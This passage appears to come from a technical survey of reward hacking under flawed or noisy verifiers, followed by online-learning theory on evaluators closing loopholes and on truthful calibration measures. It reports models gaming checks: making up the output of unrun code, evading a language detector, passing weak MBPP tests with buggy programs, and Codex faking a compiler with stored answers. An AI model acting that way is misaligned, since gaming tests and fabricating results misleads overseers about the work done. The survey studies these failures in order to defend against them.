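Plesner and colleagues also found a limit to the averaging identity. They compared four ways of flipping 10% of the results, all with the same mean score for any given answer. The best scores were about 0.89 when the flips affected the whole group together, 0.864 when they affected individual answers, and 0.854 when they affected individual test results. Each comparison used only a few runs, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect a difference. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses every advantage, so the average push is 1 − 2p times the push without noise, where p is the probability of inversion. Flipping individual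 results changes the spread that GRPO divides by, so equal mean scores don't guarantee equal mean pushes. The identity is therefore only approximate for an agent trained with GRPO, although it is exact for one that maximizes expected score.

### When false positives follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random flips with errors that depend on the answer. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract long decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, the success rate rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built specific faults into the checker.

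| Fault in the checker | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Slower, but reaches a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, but reaches a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower, but still improves |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
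| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

False negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese. The other kept repeating certain English words, which fooled the language detector.

Systematic false positives were worse. Rewarding a particular word could change how the models answered. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "Python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. The checker rewarded the made-up numbers, and the models lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

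The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either both sides or only one. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more damage, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A rare pattern could also fade if the answers containing it were usually wrong, because training on the correct answers made it rarer.

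Using a perfect checker at one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving, but the collapsing runs needed it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### A real test suite with real gaps

Egashira and colleagues designed their faults, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested faults already present in MBPP. MBPP's original test suites have about three tests per task. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more per task, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept.

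Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, with the same random seeds and amount of computing. Zhang rewarded one set using the original tests and the other using only the extra tests. The main comparison used a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five training runs per set and 400 steps per run. Zhang registered the main predictions and analysis method in advance, then repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size. Zhang evaluated all the models on 292 tasks they had not trained on, always using the extra tests.

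The models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the final exam they were 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat any gap below 1.5 points as acceptable. Both sets of models had improved, so a failure to learn does not explain the small gap.

Some of the extra reward went to faulty programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 Qwen programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% contained real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as time limits or faults in the extra tests. This analysis was exploratory, and the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. The figure started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang's rules excused more programs. The shares were 45.37% for DeepSeek and 62.78% for Llama, though Zhang checked the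 Llama programs less thoroughly.

Exploitation did not grow, however. The share of rewarded programs that had been wrongly accepted held steady for Qwen and Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. Zhang then trained fresh DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the Llama test could have missed a moderate increase. The models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes before training. Training kept rewarding these mistakes but didn't teach the models to seek them out.

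This is evidence against the simplest worry about persistent errors, that any gap in a test suite will eventually dominate training. One reason is that a correct program and a wrongly accepted one earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favor the wrong one when both appear in a group. Exploiting the gap earns more reward than writing correct programs only on tasks that the model rarely solves correctly. In roughly 12% of the Qwen groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs.

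The difference from Egashira and colleagues' results may also come from how well an exploit transfers between tasks. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success taught the model an exploit it could reuse on the next. A gap in the tests for one MBPP exercise is usually no help with another. Codex's use of stored answers to fake a C compiler was closer to the "python" exploit, since the same trick worked on all the visible tests.

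Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a few hundred training steps and short tasks. With five runs per set, the experiment could not reliably detect a true gap of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. Zhang also notes that reward hacking reportedly gets worse as tasks get longer. A much more capable agent on a long task would have more ways to find an exploit, and more reason to use one if it could not finish the task honestly.

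### When pure noise raises scores

If every answer has the same chance of a reward, m(x) is the same for every x, so by the averaging identity the agent has no reason to change. Yet when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers at random in *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

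Shao and colleagues trace the effect to *clipping*, a safety feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its limit, because that would be above 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens than on common ones, so the model drifts towards whatever it already tends to do.

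This model already tended to work through problems in Python code without running it. Shao and colleagues found that its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. That increase can't fully explain the improvement, because even using code in every answer would have added only about 11.5 points if both accuracies had stayed the same. Llama and OLMo models, which tend to solve problems differently, mostly gained nothing from such rewards or got worse.

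Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They trained the same Qwen model on random rewards without clipping, and it often still improved, while runs with clipping sometimes declined. They argue that models that already answer most questions correctly lose less when the rewards are random. They also cite other researchers' work in which random rewards did not reliably help.

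Whatever the cause, these results don't contradict the averaging identity, which describes what an agent would prefer if it maximized expected score. When the score doesn't favor any behavior, side effects of the training algorithm determine what happens. An evaluator who adds so much noise that exploits no longer raise the expected score may therefore strengthen the model's existing habits, which could include exploits.

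### Is it worth slowing the search?

With random flips, the exploit still has the highest expected score, but the agent takes longer to learn it. That delay might be useful if the flips didn't also slow honest learning. By the same formula as before, an agent that could raise its honest pass rate from 0.6 to 0.7 needs about 173 attempts at each rate to notice the improvement without noise, and about 514 with 20% flips. That is about 3 times as many attempts, while the exploit takes 4.7 times as many. With the flips, the exploit is still far easier to notice than the honest improvement, taking 27 attempts compared with 514.

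A developer who controls the training run can get the same delay more cheaply by stopping training earlier. In Rad and colleagues' model, 800 steps at J = 0.5 achieve about as much as 400 steps without noise. Stopping after 400 noiseless steps leaves the agent about as far from the exploit and halves the computing bill.

Slowing the agent is more useful when the evaluator can't control how hard it searches but can limit how many scores it sees. An outside agent with ten scored submissions could test honest work and the exploit five times each. That is nearly enough to compare them without noise, but far too few with 20% flips. This protection works only against trial and error. An agent that can read the test code, or guess how it works, may know before seeing any scores that stored answers will pass.

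In Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles, the order of learning mattered more than its speed, because honest attempts had to improve before bluffing crowded them out. Flips that shrink both rewards by the same factor would slow both kinds of learning without helping either. It did help to reward honest answers generously at first and reduce the reward once the model had become good at them. On harder puzzles, three models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and none ended above 47%.

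A slower search could also give people time to notice an exploit and fix the tests. But they would have to examine the work itself, because *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no one can tell from a checker's own records which of the answers it accepted are wrong.

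## Whether an evaluator can learn to close loopholes against a noisy opponent

So far the evaluator has kept one scoring rule while the agent searched it for exploits. Real evaluators change their rules in response. When someone discovers that a table of stored outputs passes the tests, the evaluator adds a check for such tables, and the agent or its successor looks for another exploit. This could go on forever. *Online learning* is the study of learners that repeatedly make a prediction, find out whether it was right and update. Its theorists have worked out when this kind of process ends, and a little noise in the agent's actions can make it end when it otherwise wouldn't.

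### Measuring an evaluator that learns

In each of T rounds, the evaluator picks a rule that accepts or rejects work, and the agent picks a behaviour, knowing everything that happened in earlier rounds. The evaluator applies the rule and then learns the correct verdict. Accepting bad work and rejecting good work both count as errors.

No evaluator can promise few errors on every task, because some tasks may be hopeless for any rule it could use. Theorists therefore fix a class of rules and measure *regret*:

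regret = the evaluator's errors − the errors of the best single rule in the class, chosen in hindsight

The evaluator is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For example, if it has made 100 extra errors after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, its rate of extra errors has fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

### Thresholds

Suppose the evaluator looks only at the share of a program that is stored data, a number between 0 and 1. Programs above some cutoff are cheating and the rest are fine, but the evaluator doesn't know the cutoff. Its class contains one rule for each possible cutoff.

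This class has a *VC dimension* of 1, the lowest a useful class can have. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. Some cutoffs accept a program at 0.5 and others reject it, but no cutoff rejects a program at 0.3 and accepts one at 0.7. Any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned from random examples drawn from one fixed distribution.

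An opponent who chooses the examples can force far more errors. It starts with a program at 0.5. If the evaluator accepts, the opponent reveals that the correct verdict is "reject", so the cutoff lies below 0.5. The opponent then tries 0.25. If the evaluator rejects, the correct verdict is "accept", and the cutoff lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The next program is at 0.375, and so on. Every verdict the evaluator gives is wrong, yet some cutoff always fits all the correct verdicts so far. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of errors an opponent can force in this way, and for thresholds it is infinite. An evaluator that guesses at random is wrong only half the time, but it also never stops making errors.

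The opponent must aim more and more precisely to keep this up. After 50 halvings, the remaining interval is less than a million-billionth wide. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, point out that a σ-smooth opponent can't reliably land inside the interval once it is narrower than σ. With σ = 0.01, six halvings leave an interval of 1/64, which can still hold all the opponent's probability. After seven halvings the width is 1/128, and at most 78% of the probability fits inside. That limit falls to 10% after ten halvings and about 0.01% after twenty. The evaluator already knows how to judge programs outside the interval, so they do no harm.

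If σ is one millionth instead, the opponent can no longer aim effectively after 20 halvings rather than seven. Making its aim 10,000 times more precise gains it only 13 more halvings.

For uniform noise of width w, Rakhlin and colleagues proved that some learner's regret is at most

2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/w)))

This is 887 errors over 10,000 rounds when w = 0.1, and 1,009 when w is one millionth. The interval is divided into bins so narrow that two noisy inputs almost never share one, so the learner has to consider only a finite list of cutoffs, one for each bin.

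### Many features and an adaptive opponent

A realistic rule uses more than one number. A linear rule that weighs nine features and applies a cutoff to the total has a VC dimension of 10, and its Littlestone dimension is infinite, like that of thresholds. In their 2021 paper, Haghtalab and colleagues proved that for any class of VC dimension d, some learner keeps its expected regret against any adaptive σ-smooth opponent to about

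√(T d ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ))

leaving out constants and some very slowly growing factors. For T = 10,000 and d = 10, the first term is about 1,070 errors at σ = 0.01 and 1,440 at σ = one millionth. Because of the missing constants, these figures are a guide to how regret grows and not a forecast. At σ = 0.01, the first term falls from about 11% of rounds when T is 10,000 to 1.3% when T is a million.

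No learner can do much better in general. Haghtalab and colleagues show that, for some classes, an opponent can force regret of about √(T d ln(1/(dσ))). The opponent divides the inputs into 1/σ cells and draws uniformly from any cell it chooses, which σ-smoothness allows. If the rules depend only on the cell, the randomness within it makes no difference, and the opponent can play the halving game with whole cells until it runs out of them.

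σ matters much less here than it does for a fixed loophole, where the agent's chance of a hit is at most δ/σ. Cutting σ from 0.01 to one millionth multiplies that bound by 10,000 but raises the leading term of the regret by only about a third. An evaluator that learns can close a loophole after seeing it, instead of being exposed to it in every round, so the agent has to keep finding new places where the evaluator is still unsure. Noise that is far too weak to protect a fixed rule can still be enough to make the agent run out of such places.

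### The coupling argument

An adaptive opponent is hard to analyse because it can see where earlier inputs landed and steer later ones towards the same weak spot, whereas the usual statistical proofs require independent inputs. Haghtalab and colleagues deal with this in five steps.

1. They replace the class with a finite list. Every rule in the class has a stand-in on the list, and the two disagree on at most a fraction ε of uniformly random inputs. A list of (41/ε)^d rules is always long enough.
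2. The learner runs *Hedge* on the list. This algorithm gives each rule a weight, reduces the weight of rules that make errors, and picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. Its regret against the best rule on the list is about √(T ln(length of the list)).
3. That leaves the errors a rule avoids but its stand-in makes, which can happen only where the two disagree. The opponent hits any one region of disagreement with probability at most ε/σ. But there are infinitely many such regions, and an adaptive opponent might favour whichever one its earlier inputs happened to hit most.
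4. They hide the opponent's inputs in a crowd of uniformly random ones. This is the *coupling*, a way of generating two random processes together so that one constrains the other.
5. They count disagreements over the whole crowd. Adding points can only raise the count, so a limit for the crowd also holds for the opponent's inputs. The crowd's points are independent, so the usual proofs work again.

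The fourth step is easiest to see with an opponent that picks a set S containing a fraction σ of all inputs and draws uniformly from it. We can generate this opponent's input by first drawing k points uniformly from all possible inputs. If any of them fall in S, we pick one of those at random, and otherwise we draw a new point uniformly from S. In both cases the input is uniform on S. It is also one of the k points unless all of them missed S, which happens with probability (1 − σ)^k, or about 0.004% for σ = 0.01 and k = 1,000.

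Every other σ-smooth distribution on a finite set of inputs is a mixture of simple ones like this, and a similar argument covers infinite sets. The opponent may choose a new S in every round, based on everything it has seen, but the k points are uniform whatever S is, so its choices can't bias them.

The crowd is larger than the opponent's sequence by a factor of roughly 1/σ, so ε has to shrink in proportion to σ to keep the count low. Since ε affects the regret only through the logarithm of the list's length, σ also enters the regret through a logarithm. The crowd is used only in the proof, so a real evaluator never has to draw it.

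### What low regret leaves open

Regret compares the evaluator with the best rule in its class, and that rule may be easy to game. Suppose the class consists of cutoffs on the visible pass rate in the C compiler task. Codex's table of stored outputs passed more of the visible tests than its real compiler did, so any cutoff that accepts the compiler also accepts the table. If half the submissions are tables and half are compilers, the best cutoff is wrong half the time, and so is an evaluator with zero regret.

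The remedy is a richer class, for example one that also uses the results of hidden tests. This adds fairly little regret, since doubling the VC dimension raises the leading term by about 40%. But someone has to think of the feature that separates exploits from honest work, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

The evaluator also needs the correct verdict after every round, which can take a lot of work over 10,000 rounds if each verdict requires a careful inspection. If the flawed test suite supplies the verdicts instead, the evaluator only learns to agree with the test suite.

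The theorem limits the evaluator's errors but does not show that honesty is the agent's best response. A weak version of that result follows if some rule in the class is never wrong and honest work gives the agent its best chance of producing something good. Each error then gives an exploiting agent at most one extra acceptance or denies an honest agent at most one, so the total advantage of exploiting is at most twice the regret. At σ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 0.21 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.025 per round over a million. The evaluation therefore becomes approximately incentive compatible on average in the long run, although an exploit may still benefit the agent in any particular round, especially an early one.

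### Learnable in principle, but hard to compute

With d = 10 and ε = 0.00001, the finite list in the proof could contain more than 10⁶⁶ rules. The regret depends on this number only through its logarithm, about 152, but Hedge as described has to store and update a weight for every rule. The theorem therefore proves that learning is possible but does not give a method that anyone could run.

Blanchard and Kpotufe likewise say that their general procedures are usually inefficient but can become efficient for linear classifiers and some other classes. They also cite *oracle-efficient* algorithms for smooth opponents. These avoid the list by repeatedly calling a routine that finds the best rule for a given set of data, so they are only as fast as that routine.

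A simpler method, *empirical risk minimization*, sometimes works. It uses whichever rule has made the fewest errors on all the data so far, which is what developers approximate when they retrain a classifier. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) shows that its average error goes to zero against smooth opponents if some rule in the class is always right. Retraining after each round is therefore sound in that case, though the paper's bound is much weaker than the one for Hedge.

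### When the evaluator doesn't know the base distribution

The list of stand-ins depends on the base distribution, the fixed distribution against which smoothness is measured. For thresholds on an interval, the uniform distribution is a natural choice. For an agent's programs, the base distribution would have to describe what agents of this kind tend to produce, which an evaluator can only estimate for a new model.

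*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) presents R-Cover, an algorithm that doesn't need to know the base measure or σ. It builds its list from the inputs it has already seen, and its regret grows like √(dT/σ), apart from logarithmic factors in T. Regret therefore grows with 1/√σ instead of a logarithm of 1/σ, and a matching lower bound rules out any real improvement.

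The table compares the two growth rates for T = 10,000 and d = 10, again without constants or extra logarithmic factors. The last column gives the δ/σ bound for an evaluator that never updates and has one loophole with δ = 10⁻⁸.

| σ | Regret, base known | Regret, base unknown | Chance of hitting the fixed loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,070 | 3,160 | 0.0001% |
| 0.0001 | 1,270 | 31,600 | 0.01% |
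| 0.000001 | 1,440 | 316,000 | 1% |

Regret can't exceed the number of rounds, so a bound above 10,000 guarantees nothing. Even the 3,160 figure is optimistic, because it leaves out a factor of (ln T)^(5/2) in the proved bound for R-Cover, which is about 257 here.

The lower bound comes with explicit constants. For some class of VC dimension d, an opponent can force at least

min( √(dT(1 − σ)/σ) / 12, T/24 )

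errors, even though one rule in the class is always right. With d = 10 and σ = one millionth, the second term is the smaller one until T reaches about 40 million. In any game up to that length, then, some opponent can make the evaluator wrong in at least one round in 24. Very weak noise is useful only to an evaluator that already has a good idea of what the agent is likely to do.

### How little noise is enough

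σ-smoothness is a strict condition, because it limits the probability of every set in proportion to its size. Blanchard and colleagues asked how far it can be relaxed. They call a family of distributions *generalized smooth* if, for some base distribution U and some function ρ,

μ(A) ≤ ρ(U(A)) for every set A and every distribution μ in the family

where ρ(z) shrinks to zero as z does. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(z) = z/σ. With ρ(z) = √z, the agent could hit a loophole of probability 0.0001 up to 1% of the time and one of probability 10⁻⁸ up to 0.01% of the time.

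They proved that an evaluator can learn every class of finite VC dimension if and only if the opponent's distributions are generalized smooth. The condition is necessary even for the much weaker goal of making the average error eventually vanish on threshold-like classes when some rule is always right. If the condition fails, there are infinitely many separate regions, each of which the opponent can hit with at least some fixed probability. The opponent can then order the regions and play the halving game on them forever.

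This suggests a test that a designer can apply without knowing σ. The designer chooses a probability ε and finds the largest number of non-overlapping kinds of behaviour such that the agent could produce any one of them with probability at least ε if it tried. Blanchard and colleagues call this the *fragmentation number*, N. An evaluator that knows the family of distributions can achieve regret of about √(dT ln(TN)) + εT.

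If the agent has only finitely many possible behaviours, N is finite even without noise, but it may be enormous. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. With d = 10, this bound stays above one error per round for about 115,000 rounds. Noise that prevents the agent from choosing each token exactly would reduce N, and the bound would then fall below one error per round sooner.

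The condition is this broad because it must cover every class of finite VC dimension. A weaker condition is enough for an evaluator that has settled on one class. Blanchard and Kpotufe consider only regions where two rules in the class disagree, since an input on which all the rules agree can't add to the regret. For opponents that fix their plans in advance, they define a branching game in which each step uses a region of disagreement that the opponent can hit with probability at least ε. A class of finite VC dimension is learnable against these opponents exactly when the length of this game is limited for every ε. Adaptive opponents require a more complicated condition in general. For linear rules, however, adaptive opponents are no harder to learn against than those with fixed plans, and one algorithm learns whenever learning is possible, without knowing how the opponent is limited.

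### Comparing with a more cautious rule

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) instead removes the noise, so the opponent can aim perfectly, and compares the evaluator with a weaker rival rule. It counts that rule as wrong whenever the rule misjudges the input or anything within a distance γ of it. For thresholds with γ = 0.01, the paper's bound works out to at most 222 extra errors in 10,000 rounds, with no hidden constant.

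In the halving game, the opponent soon places every input within γ of the cutoff. The rival then counts as wrong in nearly every round, so the guarantee holds but means little. For an evaluation, the result is useful when good and bad work differ clearly on the features the evaluator measures, but it offers almost no protection when a tiny edit can turn honest work into an exploit. A milder version of the benchmark applies Gaussian perturbations to the input and requires the rival to be right on slightly more than half of them.

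### When the agent wants to be accepted

The opponents considered so far want the evaluator to make errors. An AI agent usually only wants a good score, and it adapts to whatever rule is in force. Ordinary regret doesn't account for this, because it compares the evaluator with other rules on the same inputs, even though the agent would have submitted something else under a different rule. Research on *online strategic classification* instead uses *Stackelberg regret*, which compares the evaluator with the best fixed rule as it would have performed if agents had responded to that rule (Podimata, 2025, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*).

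*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) describes the agents' options with a *manipulation graph*. Each point is a possible submission, and a line joins two submissions if an agent can turn one into the other. An agent changes its submission only if doing so gets it accepted, and the change doesn't affect its true quality. An adversary chooses which agent arrives next.

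One of their examples can easily be restated in terms of program formats. A good program starts in a plain format and can convert to any of ten special formats. Each bad program starts in one of the special formats and can convert only to the plain one. The evaluator has ten rules, each accepting a single special format. Every rule classifies the good program correctly, because the program can always convert to the format the rule accepts.

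Now suppose the evaluator follows the majority of its rules, a standard method that works well when nobody adapts. Nine of the ten rules reject any given format, so the majority rejects everything, including the good program. Each rule would have been right on its own, so the error doesn't count against any of them, and the evaluator learns nothing and keeps repeating it. Ahmadi and colleagues give a better method, which accepts a format even when far fewer than half the rules do. But they prove that in a graph where a submission can have up to Δ alternatives, an adversary can force at least Δ − 1 errors on any evaluator that doesn't randomize.

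Randomizing helps only if the evaluator times it correctly. Suppose it announces a probability of acceptance for each format and makes the draw after the agent submits. The adversary can always respond:

- If the plain format has at least a 50% chance, a bad program arrives and converts to it.
- If a special format has at least a 50% chance, a bad program arrives already in that format.
- If every format has less than a 50% chance, the good program arrives.

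In each case the evaluator is wrong at least half the time, or at least 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds. Each bad program would fool only one of the ten rules used alone, so the best fixed rule makes at most 1,000 errors. The gap between these error counts, called regret, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that no evaluator can avoid this linear growth in general when the draw comes after the response.

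Suppose instead that the evaluator draws one of the ten rules and reveals it before the agent submits. The good program converts to the right format and is always accepted, while a bad program gets through only one time in ten. The evaluator now makes at most about 1,000 errors, roughly as many as the best fixed rule could make on the worst sequence. The adversary must still choose the next agent before the draw; otherwise it could send a bad program in the format the evaluator is about to accept.

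This seems to contradict the earlier finding that noise protects an evaluation only if it comes after the agent's choice, but here the good program also has to adapt to be accepted, and it can't do that when the draw is hidden. Revealing the drawn rule helps when honest agents need to know what the evaluator expects, such as an output format. If honest work would be accepted under any of the rules, revealing the drawn one would help only the exploiters.

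Ahmadi and colleagues have the evaluator accept everything in a few randomly chosen rounds so that it can learn quickly. Agents then have no reason to alter their work, so the evaluator sees it in its original form and can test every rule against it. The drawback is that the evaluator accepts any bad work submitted in those rounds. An evaluator of AI agents could do the same, but a model that has learned to game tests during training might keep gaming them even when it has nothing to gain.

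*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) lowered the regret bound for revealed draws to about √(T ln n), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of rules. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, this is roughly 260 errors, compared with about 2,000 under the earlier bound for adaptive adversaries, ignoring constants. The paper also shows that when some rule in the class is perfect, randomizing can reduce errors in short games, but in long ones an adversary can still force errors in proportion to the Littlestone dimension times Δ, as it can against an evaluator that doesn't randomize.

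These results assume that the evaluator knows the manipulation graph. That is reasonable for a loan application, where an expert can list what an applicant might change, but much less so for a coding agent that can rewrite its whole program. Hutton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the graph is unknown, the number of errors can grow in proportion to the number of rules, which is no better than trying each rule in turn until it fails.

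## Scoring forecasts: a case where noise restores honest reporting

The guarantees so far limit how often an exploit works or how many errors an evaluator makes. Research on probability forecasts comes closer to incentive compatibility itself. Here the agent is a forecaster that states in each round how likely some event is, such as rain tomorrow, and it should report the probability it actually believes. Under one useful family of scores, honest reporting can be far from the best strategy, but a little noise in the world makes it nearly the best.

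### Calibration and how to fake it

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events that it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it reports. Real records rarely match exactly, so evaluators use a *calibration measure*, a penalty that grows with the mismatch. The best-known one is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator groups the rounds by forecast, takes the absolute difference between the number of events and the sum of the forecasts in each group, and adds up these differences.

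*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how to game this. Rounds come in blocks of three. The first event is a fair coin landing heads, the second never happens, and the third always happens. The forecaster knows these probabilities, so its honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so the honest forecaster's expected penalty is about 4.

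A strategic forecaster can get a penalty of zero every time. It also says 50% for the coin. If the coin lands heads, it says 50% again for the second event, which it knows won't happen. If the coin lands tails, it says 50% for the third event, which it knows will happen. Each block contains two forecasts of 50%, and exactly one of the two events happens. The record is perfectly calibrated, even though in every block the forecaster has hidden something it knew.

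Haghtalab and colleagues say that a measure has an α–β *truthfulness gap* if, in some forecasting problem, the best strategy has an expected penalty of at most α while honest forecasting has at least β. In the coin example the gap runs from 0 to order √T, where T is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds double the honest penalty. Conversely, a measure is (α, β)-truthful if, in every problem,

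honest penalty ≤ α × lowest achievable penalty + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, honesty is always optimal, and the measure is incentive compatible in the exact sense.

ECE can do much worse than in the coin example. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two honest forecasts are equal, so each forms its own group and misses the outcome (0 or 1) by at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every time has just one group, and the average penalty per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds add up.

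### Why not use a proper scoring rule?

A *proper scoring rule* makes honesty the best policy in each round separately, with no noise at all. Squared error is one example. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports r, the expected squared error is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the report, and reporting r = p makes it zero. Over the 100 blocks above, the honest forecaster's expected total is 25, and the strategic forecaster's is 50.

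An evaluator who only wants honest forecasts can stop here. But the second term, which measures how unpredictable the events are, can make an inaccurate forecaster look better than an honest one. Honest forecasts of a fair coin score 0.25 every round. Someone who says 20% for events with a 10% chance averages 0.10, a better score, even though every forecast is twice what it should be.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore look for measures that are *complete* and *sound*. Roughly, a measure is complete if its penalty per round goes to zero for correct forecasts of repeated, identical events, and sound if that penalty doesn't go to zero for forecasts that are consistently wrong. Proper scoring rules are sound but not complete. The established calibration measures that the researchers examined are both complete and sound, but all have large truthfulness gaps.

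### Scoring a random half of the rounds

Their remedy starts from an existing measure, *smooth calibration error*. Let r_t be the report in round t, and let x_t be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

the maximum over f of Σ f(r_t)(x_t − r_t)

where f can be any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Because f gives similar reports similar weights, the measure doesn't split 50% and 50.1% into unrelated groups. But the strategic forecaster in the coin example still gets zero.

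To compute the *subsampled smooth calibration error*, the evaluator includes each round with probability 1/2, computes the penalty on the included rounds only, and averages over all possible selections. This breaks up the strategic forecaster's pairs, because a selection often includes the coin flip but leaves out the round that was meant to balance it. In the example, the strategic forecaster has 200 errors of +½ or −½ that cancel exactly, and the honest forecaster has 100 such errors with random signs. After random selection, the two totals have the same probability distribution, so both strategies have an expected penalty of about 2.8.

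Random flips of a test verdict could not change the agent's preferences, but random selection of rounds can, because the evaluator selects the rounds before taking the absolute value of the total. Selection lowers the mean penalty for honest forecasting from 4.0 to 2.8 and raises the mean penalty for strategic forecasting from 0 to 2.8. An evaluator who draws a single selection, instead of averaging over all of them, must keep it secret until the last forecast. Otherwise the forecaster could balance its errors within the selection.

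Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this measure is truthful up to a constant factor for every forecasting problem. Let V be the sum of p(1 − p) over all rounds. When V is at least 1, honest forecasts have a penalty of order √V. To show that no strategy does much better, they count the rounds in which the outcome differs from the report by at least ½. Each round has at least a p(1 − p) chance of being one of these, whatever the report, so there are usually at least about V of them. Adding up the errors in a random half of these rounds gives a total of order √V or more, however the forecaster arranged their signs.

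### Forecasts that people act on

Smooth calibration error can be small even when forecasts lead people to bad decisions. Suppose a forecaster says 49.9% on 50 days when it rains and 50.1% on 50 days when it stays dry. Someone who takes an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not is wrong every day, while someone who always takes one is right half the time. Yet the smooth calibration error is small, because each forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of 50%, and forecasting 50% every day would have been perfectly calibrated.

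*U-Calibration error* measures this kind of harm as the largest regret any user could have from trusting the forecasts instead of acting on the best single forecast in every round. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, call a measure *decision-theoretic* if it is always at least a fixed fraction of the U-Calibration error. A low penalty under such a measure guarantees low regret to every user, whatever their stakes.

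They propose a new measure with this property, the *step calibration error*:

the maximum over α of | Σ (x_t − r_t) over the rounds with r_t ≤ α |

For each threshold α, the evaluator adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below α, then keeps the largest total. In the umbrella example, a threshold of 50% gives 50 − 24.95 = 25.05. Qiao and Zhao prove that the largest total is always at least one eighth of the U-Calibration error.

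### Why honesty fails without noise

The sharp threshold protects users, but it also makes the penalty jump when a forecast crosses it. Qiao and Zhao use this jump to build a problem that penalizes honest forecasts. Nature, the theorists' term for whatever determines the events, gives the first event a probability of ½. It raises the next probability after each event that happens and lowers it after each one that doesn't. The changes are ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, for some tiny ε. This is the earlier halving game from online learning, with probabilities in place of programs.

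Later changes in the probability are too small to undo an earlier one, so all probabilities after an event are higher than that event's probability, and all those after a non-event are lower than the non-event's. By the end, events have followed all the honest forecasts below some threshold and none of those above it. Over 10,000 rounds, about 5,000 forecasts lie below the threshold and each is too low by about ½, so the honest forecaster's penalty is about 2,500. Forecasting 50% every time gives a penalty of about 40.

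Changing the formula doesn't help, because every complete, decision-theoretic measure has a truthfulness gap, typically from order √T to order T. If ε is small enough, the events are almost indistinguishable from fair coin flips, so the penalty for always reporting 50% is small under any complete measure, typically of order √T. But the honest forecasts leave some user with regret of order T, and a decision-theoretic measure must penalize them by at least a fixed fraction of that regret. Scoring a random half of the rounds doesn't close the gap, because the same threshold separates the forecasts in every selection.

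### How noise closes most of the gap

Like the opponent in the original halving game, nature needs extreme precision for this. In Qiao and Zhao's smoothed setting, nature can only choose a distribution for each probability, with density at most 1/c everywhere, such as a uniform distribution over an interval of width c. Nature draws the true probability p_t from this distribution and shows p_t to the forecaster, who then makes a report. In the terms used earlier, nature is σ-smooth with σ = c.

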